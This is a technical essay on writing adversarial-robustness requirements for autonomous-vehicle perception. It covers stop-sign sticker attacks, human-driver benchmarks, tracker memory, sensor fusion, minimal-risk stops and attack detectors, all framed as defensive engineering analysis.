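The stop-sign requirement limits the sticker to 25% of the sign's face, a figure based on demonstrated attacks. An alternative is to require the system to correctly perceive whatever a competent, careful driver would correctly perceive in the same scene. This requirement doesn't need ε, because the limit on the disturbance is the point at which the driver would start to make mistakes. The system must therefore recognize a stop sign that is still readable with a sticker on it, but need not recognize one completely hidden by a sheet.

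### The driver in UN regulations

The standard of a competent and careful driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. According to the 2021 text on Lexploria, a legal research site, where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could".

The regulation also has two mathematical models of this driver, which separate crashes the system should prevent from those it can only make less severe. In the first, the driver notices a danger when a measure such as the time to collision crosses a threshold, then brakes fully after a delay. The second adds gentle braking in anticipation. Both models work from the vehicles' movements, so they can't predict whether a driver would recognise an altered sign. According to an introduction on the industry site MarkLines, the regulation also applies only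 to roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between directions, where stop signs are unlikely. The first model came from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, whose *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* has a separate method for evaluating disturbed perception.

In June 2026, UN regulators adopted Regulation 185, which covers systems that handle the whole driving task. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A UK proposal of 31 May, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), gives the wording as "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that level. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a related proposal that describes the driver as a "technology-neutral comparator"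 and does not assume any one method is better. The rule therefore sets a level of safety for the whole system, so a carmaker that wants a perception requirement has to derive one and justify how it did so.

### Measuring what people still recognise

Hu and colleagues, who set the frost limit of 0.84, developed an experimental way to do this. They showed photographs to about 2,000 people, for 200 milliseconds per photograph, and asked whether there was a car. Some photographs were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or noise. For each kind of change they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

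They measured the size of each change as

> visual change = 1 − VIF

The Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) formula estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives in the altered one. The visual change is 0 if people can't see the difference or if the image has improved, and 1 if no information survives. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point where people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. The human-tolerated range is everything below that point.

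They then defined two types of requirement. Correctness-preservation compares the network's accuracy on altered and original images:

> accuracy on altered images within the range ≥ accuracy on originals

Prediction-preservation compares the network's answers with its own earlier answers:

> share of answers kept within the range ≥ share kept after a barely visible change

The second type needs no correct labels, so engineers can use it on unlabelled road footage. But a network that always mistakes a particular stop sign for an advertisement would satisfy it. The first type has the same gap as ISO's performance drop, so both types also need a minimum accuracy.

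The two ranges can differ considerably. When the contrast changed, people maintained their accuracy up to a visual change of 0.77, but their individual answers became less consistent from 0.28. The ranges also depend on the photographs. For frost, the correctness limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on tiny, blurry ones, so a carmaker can't copy either figure for its own camera.

None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed because of very small drops in accuracy. On the ordinary photographs with frost, the best network's accuracy fell from 99.74% to 99.54%. The statistical rule was also strict. To allow for sampling error in the noise test, it required one network to score about 1 percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, although the network's clean score was already 99.53%. A contract should state an acceptable drop, such as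 one percentage point, and require enough test images to measure it.

### Newer experiments

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method has developed further. A stop-sign detector has to locate the sign as well as classify it, and *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits the requirement into those two parts. The paper proves that a detector that meets both parts also meets the combined requirement, though the reverse may not hold. Two detectors of people had the same average precision, 0.39, but one scored higher on the locating part (0.81 against 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the other on the classifying part (0.84 against 0.73). A carmaker could use such results to decide which part of a detector to improve.

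Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 14 kinds of image damage, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. They scored each network by the share of human performance it matched across the whole range of visual change, so a network scores 1 only if it is at least as good as people throughout that range. No network scored 1 for accuracy. With one kind of noise, the top three networks beat people once the visual change exceeded 0.85, but people did better on less damaged images. The gaps were largest for blur, which matters for a moving camera.

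A year later, networks compared better with people in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested 58 models on six artificial distortions chosen to be unlike anything in the models' training data. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, and were far ahead on images partly covered with assorted picture patches. The two studies used different networks and different damage, so they don't conflict, but whether a network is as good as a person clearly depends on the kind of damage. Both studies also measured typical cases, and nobody designed the LAION-C patches to fool a particular network.

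The models also made different mistakes than people did. Their agreement with people scored between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means two observers agree no more than by chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. The pass criterion should therefore compare results sign by sign, not just on average. If people miss 10 of 100 altered signs and the network misses 8 others, the network has the better average but has still missed eight signs that people could see.

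### Applying the standard to attacks

The human standard works well for stickers that people ignore. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on the same idea, with no norm limit. Attackers could submit any image to a network that distinguished birds from bicycles. An attack succeeded only if every human judge was certain of the answer and the network confidently gave the other one. The rules excluded objects partly hidden by something else, so a carmaker that applied them to stickers would have to drop that exclusion.

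Hu and colleagues' tests would need two larger changes. First, they would have to search the range that people tolerate for the worst case, as an attacker does, instead of altering images at random. A PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 is probably well inside that range, yet random frost or noise would almost never reproduce it. Second, they would need another measure of difficulty for objects stuck on signs, because VIF suits blur, noise and similar damage to the whole image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty directly from the drop in people's accuracy. That would work for stickers too, although someone would have to run the experiment with altered signs.

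With other attacks, the standard can settle what the car should perceive without limiting what the attacker may do:

| Attack | What a driver perceives | What the standard requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sticker on the sign | A stop sign with a sticker | The car recognises the sign | How hard the tester searches |
| Convincing fake stop sign | A stop sign | Nothing, as the driver would stop too | Whether a map should reveal the fake |
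| Infrared light on the sign | An ordinary stop sign | The car recognises the sign | The strongest light allowed |
| False lidar wall | An empty road | The car does not brake for it | The number of false points and their duration |
| Pattern that a network reads as a sign | A logo or graffiti | The car ignores it | What to do if some people see a sign |

The problem with using a human driver as the reference is clearest with infrared light. People can't see it, so a stronger infrared lamp doesn't make a sign any harder for them to read. Taken literally, the standard would require the car to read the sign even when the lamp has turned the camera image completely white. No supplier could accept that, so the requirement still needs a limit on infrared irradiance at the sign, in watts per square metre. Lidar attacks need their own limits for the same reason.

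Under this standard, the supplier has an excuse if the attack would also fool a competent human driver. A black sheet over a stop sign is a borderline case, because many drivers would recognise the octagonal outline or stop at the line on the road anyway. Whether the car must do the same depends on whether the requirement covers reading the sign or inferring that one is there.

The last row of the table describes the patterns by Ma and colleagues, which had an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests. Prediction-preservation applies to this attack in principle, because adding graffiti to a wall should not change the answer "no stop sign". But if some people take a pattern for a real sign and others don't, human judgement doesn't determine whether the car should stop.

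### Which people, and how they look

Shen, Hu and colleagues recruited online workers and measured their average performance, while the LAION-C study tested students with normal eyesight and compared models with the best of them. Neither group represents competent, careful drivers. A panel for the stop sign should consist of licensed drivers from the country where the car will be sold, because stop signs differ between countries. Japan's, for example, is a red triangle.

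Viewing time can also change how well people perform. Hu and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds, partly to make the comparison with a network fair, and the LAION-C study allowed 2.5 seconds. At 48.29 km/h, the car travels 2.7 m in 200 milliseconds and 33.5 m in 2.5 seconds. A driver has about 4.3 seconds between 83 m and the dry stopping distance of 25.84 m, but spends some of that time checking mirrors and traffic. A very short viewing time lowers people's scores, which makes the requirement easier for the supplier to meet. A video of the approach would be more realistic than a single photograph.

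The panel could watch the video on a screen, where they see only what the camera recorded, or look at the sign directly from a car. Each pixel of the camera in the running example covers about 1.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Normal eyesight can separate details about 1 arcminute apart, but many licensing authorities accept half that sharpness, about 2 arcminutes, which is slightly coarser than the camera. A screen test is fairer for a requirement on the network, since a software supplier can't improve the lens. For a requirement on the whole vehicle, the comparison should be with drivers on the road, because a missed sign can endanger other road users whichever component missed it.

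People will also disagree. Brown and colleagues required at least three judges to be unanimous, but the effect of this rule depends on the size of the panel. If each judge has a 95% chance of recognising the altered sign, three judges all recognise it 86% of the time, and twenty judges only 36% of the time. A supplier could exclude most stickers simply by asking for a bigger panel. A fixed share works better. The entry for appearance in attacker profile A could read:

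> At least 18 of 20 licensed drivers, shown a video of the approach from 83 m to 25.84 m, identify the altered sign as a stop sign that applies to them.

A sign that 95% of drivers recognise would qualify about 92% of the time, and one that 75% recognise only about 9% of the time. The phrase "applies to them" excludes pictures of stop signs, such as one on an advertisement. Xu and colleagues warn that a test cannot show whether a network sees as people do if people can only guess at the images. In 11 of the 65 conditions they analysed, people did not do measurably better than guessing.

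A search may try thousands of designs, too many for the panel to judge. The tester therefore still needs the 25% area limit to guide the search, and shows the panel only the most effective designs.

### A stricter or a looser standard

One reason to require more than human performance is that cars with the same software share its mistakes. A sticker that fools one driver may not fool the next, but it could fool every car running that software. Networks already outperform people on some kinds of damage, so requiring only human-level performance there would let a supplier deliver less than the technology can do. A car can also have a map or lidar, which could help when a sign is unreadable. The UN wording sets only a minimum, so it allows a carmaker to ask for more.

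Suppliers have reasonable arguments for a looser standard. Hu and colleagues concede that human performance may seem too hard to match, and two years later no network in the larger study matched it across the full range. A camera may also have less resolution than the eye. A car that misses the sign at 80 m but recognises it at 40 m can still stop on a dry road, so requiring it to match people at every distance would reject some safe cars.

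For the stop sign, it makes sense to use people to decide which stickers count, and the stopping distance to decide when the car must recognise the sign. Human drivers can also help set P, the required share of correct stops, which is still undecided. If competent drivers stop at the altered sign in 99% of approaches, a P of 95% is below the human standard. Raising P to 99% with the same statistical confidence would require 299 approaches without a failure, instead of the current 59.

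## Dividing the requirement between the network and the rest of the vehicle

The stop-sign requirement covers the whole car, but a carmaker may buy the detector, the map and the brakes from different companies. Each supplier therefore needs its own requirement that a tester can check without the rest of the car. However, a car can stop reliably with a detector that fails a test on single images, or run the sign with one that passes.

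In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a sticker that hid a stop sign from one detector in 71.2% of frames never made the car run the sign. A sticker redesigned for another detector succeeded in only 62.3% of frames, but at 35 mph the car ran the sign in all ten runs. This happened because the redesigned sticker hid the sign in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 m, and the car needed about 20 m to brake. Under a limit of 65% missed frames, the first detector would have failed and the second would have passed.

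### Between the detector and the brakes

A tracker typically registers an object after several detections in a row and drops it after several misses in a row. These numbers are four and six in the open-source driving software Apollo, and three and five in Autoware.AI. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested one of the original stickers at 35 mph with both settings. When the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. When it braked at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign. The detector's error rates were the same each time, so the differences came from the tracker settings and the braking.

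Trackers can also prolong an error. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes an attack that fools the detector for only a few frames but misleads the tracker even after the detector has recovered. Such an attack would barely change the detector's average performance over all frames.

A map can include a stop sign that the camera misses, but an attacker can choose a sign that isn't on the map. Suppose the map contains 98% of stop signs, and a sticker defeats the camera on 90% of approaches. The map and camera would both fail on 1.8% of approaches if the attacker chose signs at random, but on 90% if the attacker chose a temporary roadworks sign missing from the map.

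A second type of sensor helps with some attacks more than others. Stickers change an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect lidar. However, lidar mostly detects a road sign's shape and not the word printed on it, so it is more useful for confirming that a wall or a pedestrian is there than for reading a sign.

Plausibility checks block commands or detections that make no physical sense. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in OpenPilot that blocks any command to brake harder than 3.5 m/s². This limits the harm from a false wall, but it also lengthens the stopping distance. With a reaction time of one second, the car in the running example would need 39 m to stop instead of 25.84 m. The detector would then have to recognise the sign when it is only 38 pixels wide,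 instead of 58. A carmaker therefore can't set the braking limit and the detector's requirement separately.

The planner can also slow the car near junctions. At 20 km/h, the car needs 7.7 m to stop on a dry road, and the camera takes about 98 more frames between 25.84 m and 7.7 m. These extra frames help the detector unless the sticker also works at close range.

### Stickers against cars on sale

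The fullest evidence on commercial cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 (all 2023), and the Hyundai Tucson (2024). They call the cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which four models they used.

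They reproduced three sticker designs from earlier research (RP2, SIB and FTE). Because they had no access to the cars' networks, they designed each sticker against two public detectors and tested whether it also worked on the cars. On the roof of a parking garage, they drove towards a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. Some cars recognise only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of sticker, public detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times.

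| Car | Stickers that hid the stop sign | Stickers that hid the speed limit | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Does not recognise this sign | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Does not recognise this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Does not recognise this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the stickers' designers tested them on other research networks. Those earlier results also poorly predicted which sticker would work on these cars. FTE had succeeded in 89.8% of the original tests but never worked on the cars. RP2 had succeeded in only 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

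Three runs is a small sample, since a sticker that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three about 5% of the time. The low speed also made the test easier for the cars. At 5 mph, a camera takes six times as many frames per metre as at 30 mph, and a car needs less than 3 m to stop. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But this share counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

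To test whether the cars retain a sign after it is hidden, Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present in every run, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. The researchers call this *spatial memorization*, meaning that the car stores the sign with its location and clears it only after driving past.

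They suggest that this memory may be a major reason why so few attacks worked. But the memory does not explain the differences between the cars. No sticker fooled C1, which had no such memory, while C2 had one and was the only car that missed a sign.

### Why inventing a sign is easier than hiding one

If a car remembers every sign it detects, a sticker has to hide the sign for the whole approach. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two vehicle-level measures. They divide the approach into m stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If h is the success rate of hiding the sign in a stretch, and a the success rate of inventing one, then

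> SysHA (hiding) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ
>
> SysAA (inventing) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds on 3.1% of approaches and inventing on 96.9%. If the two have equal rates in each stretch, hiding can never have the higher overall rate, because it must succeed in every stretch while inventing needs to succeed in at least one.

Two attacks can rank in one order when measured per frame and in the opposite order at vehicle level. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the version of SIB that hides a sign succeeded in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate of the version that makes the detector report a nonexistent sign. At vehicle level, the hiding version scored 45.1% and the other version 87.6%. A supplier who tests only for missed signs would therefore overlook the version that is more dangerous at vehicle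 level.

For a braking requirement, the tester should calculate SysHA by multiplying only over distances at which a detection still leaves room to stop. SysHA covers the last 30 m before the sign, so a detection at 7 m counts as a failed attack, although a car at 30 mph could no longer stop. SIB hid the sign in every frame between 20 and 30 m, so a car that needs 25.84 m to stop would have run the sign unless it had the sign's location from a map or another source.

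### Does one bad frame make the next more likely?

Suppose a sticker fools the detector in 90% of the roughly 56 frames between 50 m and 25 m, and the car needs only one correct frame to remember the sign. If the errors are independent, the car misses the sign on about 0.3% of approaches (0.9⁵⁶). If the errors are fully correlated, the sticker fools the detector in either every frame of an approach or none, and the car misses the sign on 90% of approaches.

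| How long the detector's state lasts | Independent chances to see the sign | Approaches with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 56 | 0.3% |
| 10 frames (4.5 m) | 5.6 | 55% |
| 30 frames (13.4 m) | 1.9 | 82% |
| The whole approach | 1 | 90% |

A supplier who says that the car's memory makes up for a weak detector is relying on the top row. There is good reason to doubt that row, because the sticker is the same in every frame, its size in the image changes slowly, and the light and the car's lane position hardly change during an approach. In the tests on commercial cars, every combination gave the same result in all three runs, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the sticker and the car than on chance.

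Published vehicle-level results also depend on this assumption. Wang, Luo and colleagues removed detections at random within each distance band, which treats the errors as independent. SysHA treats errors as fully correlated within a stretch and independent between stretches. For the sticker in the table, SysHA would give 0.3% if the car memorises a sign in one frame and 82% if memorisation takes one second. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second, so their figures combine very different assumptions.

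The tester can check whether errors are independent by keeping the frame-by-frame results of every approach. If they are independent, 59 approaches would include an average of 0.16 without a single detection. Two or more such approaches would occur only about 1% of the time, so two are enough to reject the supplier's claim. Finding none does not prove the claim, because directly supporting a figure of 0.3% would take about 1,100 approaches, all with at least one detection.

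The result also depends on how many detections the car needs. If its tracker requires four in a row and the errors are independent, the car registers the sign on about 0.5% of approaches, compared with 99.7% if one detection is enough. Correlated errors would help a car with the four-frame rule, since it would stop on the 10% of approaches where the sticker does not work. The stricter rule also protects against fake signs. If a fake fools the detector in 10% of frames, again independently, the car would register it 99.7% of the time with the one-frame rule and 0.5% with the four-frame rule. The carmaker has to choose the rule before it can tell the supplier what the detector must achieve.

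### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Carmakers that combine sensors also have to ask whether the sensors' errors are independent. If camera and lidar each miss an obstacle on 20% of approaches and their errors are independent, both would miss it on 4%. That would meet a limit of 5%, but an attacker can look for one object that defeats both sensors.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed such an object by changing the shape of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They had full knowledge of the fusion software, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded driving scenes. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. They also printed objects and tested them with real sensors. A lidar on a vehicle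 missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both the camera and the lidar missed the object at 85–90% of 20 positions.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested invented objects by copying cars and pedestrians from other recorded scenes and inserting them into matching camera and lidar data. The perception system accepted 342 of 400 (85.5%). Khan and Hasan did not build the light projector and lidar spoofer that a real attacker would need, so the result assumes an attacker who can produce near-perfect false data. They also did not test false lidar points alone, so the result does not show how much the matching camera image contributed. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes one attack that deceived a fusion system through its lidar data only, and another study in which attacking both sensors worked better than attacking either one.

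Few researchers have tested fusion this way. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found only six that interfere at the fusion stage. Sixteen propose defences that use several sensors, often without evidence that they would stop the attack in question. A supplier who responds to a failed camera test by pointing out that the car also has lidar should have to show a result for both sensors under attack.

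### When one network does most of the driving

Some driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. A carmaker cannot write a separate detector requirement for such a system, but it can still set requirements for the parts around the network.

OpenPilot has this kind of design. Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated it approaching slower cars at 50 mph, and altered the network's outputs by amounts seen in earlier patch attacks. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. When the attack changed the estimated distance to the car ahead, automatic emergency braking prevented all the accidents if it had its own sensor, but only 19% if it used the attacked data. The requirement should therefore state which data each safeguard uses.

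Safeguards can also interfere with each other, which testing each one separately would miss. When the attack affected both distance and steering, a simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. With emergency braking and the command limits added, the figure fell to 50–52%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the emergency braking, which takes priority over the driver. But with the command limits and no emergency braking, the driver prevented only 38%, so the limits seem to have caused much of the drop.

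Testers should run these systems in a closed loop, where the car carries out the network's plan and the next camera image changes accordingly. *AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end driving systems this way against blurred images, electromagnetic interference and ghost objects, and argues that earlier analyses did not capture how such disturbances spread through the control chain. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models through their text inputs, found that errors in the planned path do not fully capture an attack's effect on safety. In some of its scenarios, the car drove unsafely even without an attack, and the attack occasionally reduced one type of incident. A closed-loop test therefore needs runs without an attack for comparison.

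The requirement also needs a harmless pattern as a control. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch succeeded against all four planning networks on one recorded drive. By the same measure, a random pattern had a 100% success rate against one of them without changing that network's collision rate. A requirement based on collisions or line crossings would not count the random pattern as a successful attack.

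### Writing the split

The carmaker should keep the vehicle-level requirement as the one that decides, and derive a requirement for each part from it. For the car in the running example on a dry road, with a tracker that needs four detections, the split could look like this:

| Part | Derived requirement | Assumption about the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Reports the altered sign in four consecutive frames, the first at least 25.84 m before the line | The tracker needs no more than four |
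| Tracker and memory | Registers the sign after four consecutive detections and keeps it until the car has passed | The car knows its own position well enough to tell when it has passed |
| Map | Contains every permanent stop sign on the permitted roads | The camera must find temporary signs without help |
| Planner | Starts braking within one second of the first of the four frames | The sign stays registered |
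| Brake control | Brakes at 7.2 m/s² when the planner asks for it | No plausibility check blocks the command |

If the carmaker adds an attack detector that triggers a safe stop, it needs its own row.

The planner also needs a requirement that covers small errors in the data it receives. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran learned planners on a real car without letting them steer it. The planners' predictions of the car's path were within 0.08 m on unaltered data, but up to about 8 m off after a PGD attack on their inputs with a budget of 0.05. The attack used the same budget for every input, whatever its unit. For a position, 0.05 is probably 5 cm, but for lane curvature it could turn a straight road into a bend with a 20 m radius. The carmaker should set a separate limit for each input, based on the errors perception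 makes under attack.

The final test attacks all the parts at once. The tester receives copies of the detector, tracker, map and planner, and searches for the sticker that most often makes the car cross the line, rather than the one that causes the most missed frames. The sign should be missing from the map. The sticker must stay within attacker profile A, so the tester may not add a laser to defeat the lidar. A separate requirement for obstacles should allow objects that affect both sensors.

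The contract should also specify what happens when the part tests and the vehicle test give different results. If every part passes but the car runs the stop sign, the carmaker has divided the requirement wrongly and has to revise the division. If the detector fails but the car still stops, the car has met its requirement and the supplier has not. The carmaker could still accept the detector for this car, as long as it records which other part made up for the missed detections, because a later change to that part could make the car run the sign.

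## Requiring attack detection and a safe stop

A carmaker may doubt that any detector can recognise every altered sign. In that case it can require something else: the system may misperceive the scene under attack, as long as it notices the attack in time and carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. For the stop sign, the requirement could read:

> On at least P per cent of approaches to a stop sign that an attacker of profile A has altered, the vehicle shall either stop before the line or raise an alarm and complete manoeuvre M before the line. Without an attack, it shall start manoeuvre M at most F times per hour.

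Without the second sentence, a car that carried out the manoeuvre at every junction would pass.

This version may be no easier to meet. If a sticker hides the sign on every approach, the alarm has to work on 95% of approaches to reach a P of 95%. If perception still works on half the approaches, the alarm has to work on only 90% of the rest. The supplier should therefore report the detection rate for the approaches on which perception fails. A rate for all attacked approaches would also count alarms the car did not need.

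### Ways to stop

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a minimal-risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The UN rules of June 2026 use a newer term, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, those rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

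ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest. A project page from the British Standards Institution (BSI) lists five types in all.

| Form | What the car does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Brakes without steering | Can leave the lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | Brakes and steers within its lane | Blocks the lane; needs to know where the lane is |
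| Road-shoulder stop (type 3) | Pulls over | Needs to see free space and other traffic |
| Handover | Asks the driver to take over, and stops if the driver does not respond | Takes several seconds |

Stopping in a straight line is a weakness on bends. A car braking from 48.29 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 22.5 m, so if it kept going straight on a bend with a radius of 100 m, it would end up about 2.5 m to the side of its intended path. The handover to the driver comes from the UN rules on lane keeping, as MarkLines explains. It suits a motorway better than the approach to a stop sign, because at the 8-second reaction time that Vassilev and colleagues cite for disengagements, the car would travel 107 m before the driver braked.

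ISO 23793-1 does not cover how the system detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the possible triggers. A contract that cites the standard therefore specifies how the car stops, but still has to list a suspected attack as a reason to stop.

The car's stopping distance determines how much time is allowed for detecting an attack. A May 2026 proposal for a parallel UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback. At that deceleration, and with a one-second delay, the car in the running example needs 36 m to stop. If the alarm came 30 m before the line, the car would stop 6 m beyond it, possibly in the path of crossing traffic.

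*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that simply stopping may leave an unacceptable risk, and that a manoeuvre counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account. This is a problem under attack, because the car may have to judge those surroundings with the sensors that the attacker has just misled. As with any other safeguard, the requirement should specify which sensors the manoeuvre relies on.

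*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped in bad places. In Austin, several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and in 2026 one reportedly obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and trams. Official statistics can miss such cases. In an April 2026 comment on GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering society SAE pointed out that the UN text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its safe state in an unsafe location or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A carmaker should ask for records of both.

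### Comparing two networks

One way to notice an attack is to check whether two networks agree about the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector's labelled boxes with the output of a segmentation network, which marks each object's outline. Their method works as follows:

1. Match a box with an outline if the two overlap sufficiently (for example, by 50%) and have the same label.
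2. Calculate the share of the detector's objects that have a match (C_det), and the same share for the segmentation network (C_seg).
3. Combine the shares into a score, C = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg).
4. Raise an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

The test covered 30 pairs of networks and 1,000 driving images attacked with PGD at a budget of 16/255. The best pairs reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.9%, which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

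They also tested an attacker who knew about the check and designed each change to fool both networks in the same way. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted only one network. The adaptive attack raised the average score to 0.52 while still ruining both networks' accuracy. The AUC was still 0.95, but that may not be enough for a car. If the scores of clean and attacked images are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that catches half the attacks at this AUC also flags 1% of clean images, or 1,080 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second.

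The score also covers the whole image, which could mask an attack on one sign. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the detector but not from the segmentation network. If the sign is the only object, nothing matches and the alarm goes off. But if both networks also find the same ten cars, C_det is 10/10, C_seg is 10/11 and the score is 0.95, higher than the average score for clean images. A separate check on each sign would avoid this.

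Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also drove a test vehicle towards a printed, altered stop sign from 50 m away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 m, but the segmentation network still found it, and the method detected the attack. They had designed the sign to fool only the detector, so this was not an adaptive attack. The vehicle logged the alarm without passing it to the driving software, so the test did not include a safe stop. An alarm at 25 m would also come too late for the car in the running example.

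### Comparing cameras and moments

*AD²* includes a detector for end-to-end driving systems, which have no separate list of objects to compare. It takes six images, one from each of the left, centre and right cameras at the current moment and the one before. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. The final layer classifies the current images as normal or affected by one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, electromagnetic interference or ghost objects.

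In simulation, the detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, including 1,780 without an attack, and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. It had been trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. None of the three used a sticker, which the detector might well miss. A sticker looks much the same to every camera that sees it and moves naturally from frame to frame, so the images contain no inconsistency to detect.

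The test assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. *AD²* argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which would be hard to produce amid background noise. This may hold for two of the attacks, but the ghost objects are digital changes and do not need such patterns.

Even a perfect score on 1,780 normal samples is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as 0.17% per sample (with 95% confidence), or about 120 false alarms an hour at the simulator's 20 frames per second. The runner-up in the same comparison was 98.1% accurate but flagged 2.5% of normal samples, which would be 1,800 false alarms an hour.

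### Looking at the network's own activity

Some detectors record the values that a network's inner layers produce on ordinary images, and flag an image that produces an unusual pattern. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit think earlier detectors of this kind are too closely tied to image classifiers to work for more complex tasks.

A simpler check uses only the network's uncertainty. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) includes one in a defence for a mid-range and a long-range camera. The defence removes fine detail from the image, checks the entropy of the network's answer and combines the results from successive frames by voting. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its confidence over the possible answers. If the network splits its confidence equally between "stop" and "speed limit", the entropy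 is 1 bit. If it puts 98% on one of the two signs, the entropy is 0.14 bits, even if that sign is the wrong one. An attacker who knows of the check would therefore try to make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The whole defence roughly halved the attack success rate, from 37.4% to 18.2%. Joshi and colleagues' list of attacks includes universal patterns and attacks with limited queries, but none designed to keep the entropy low.

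### Few alarms are real

Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a day, with 0.001 false alarms and 0.00001 attacks per hour, and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Each day there are 10 false alarms and 0.1 attacks, of which the detector catches 0.09. The share of alarms that are real is

> 0.09 / (0.09 + 10) = 0.9%

A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 111,000 hours. The share also depends on the attack rate, which nobody knows. If attacks were a hundred times as frequent, 47% of alarms would be real.

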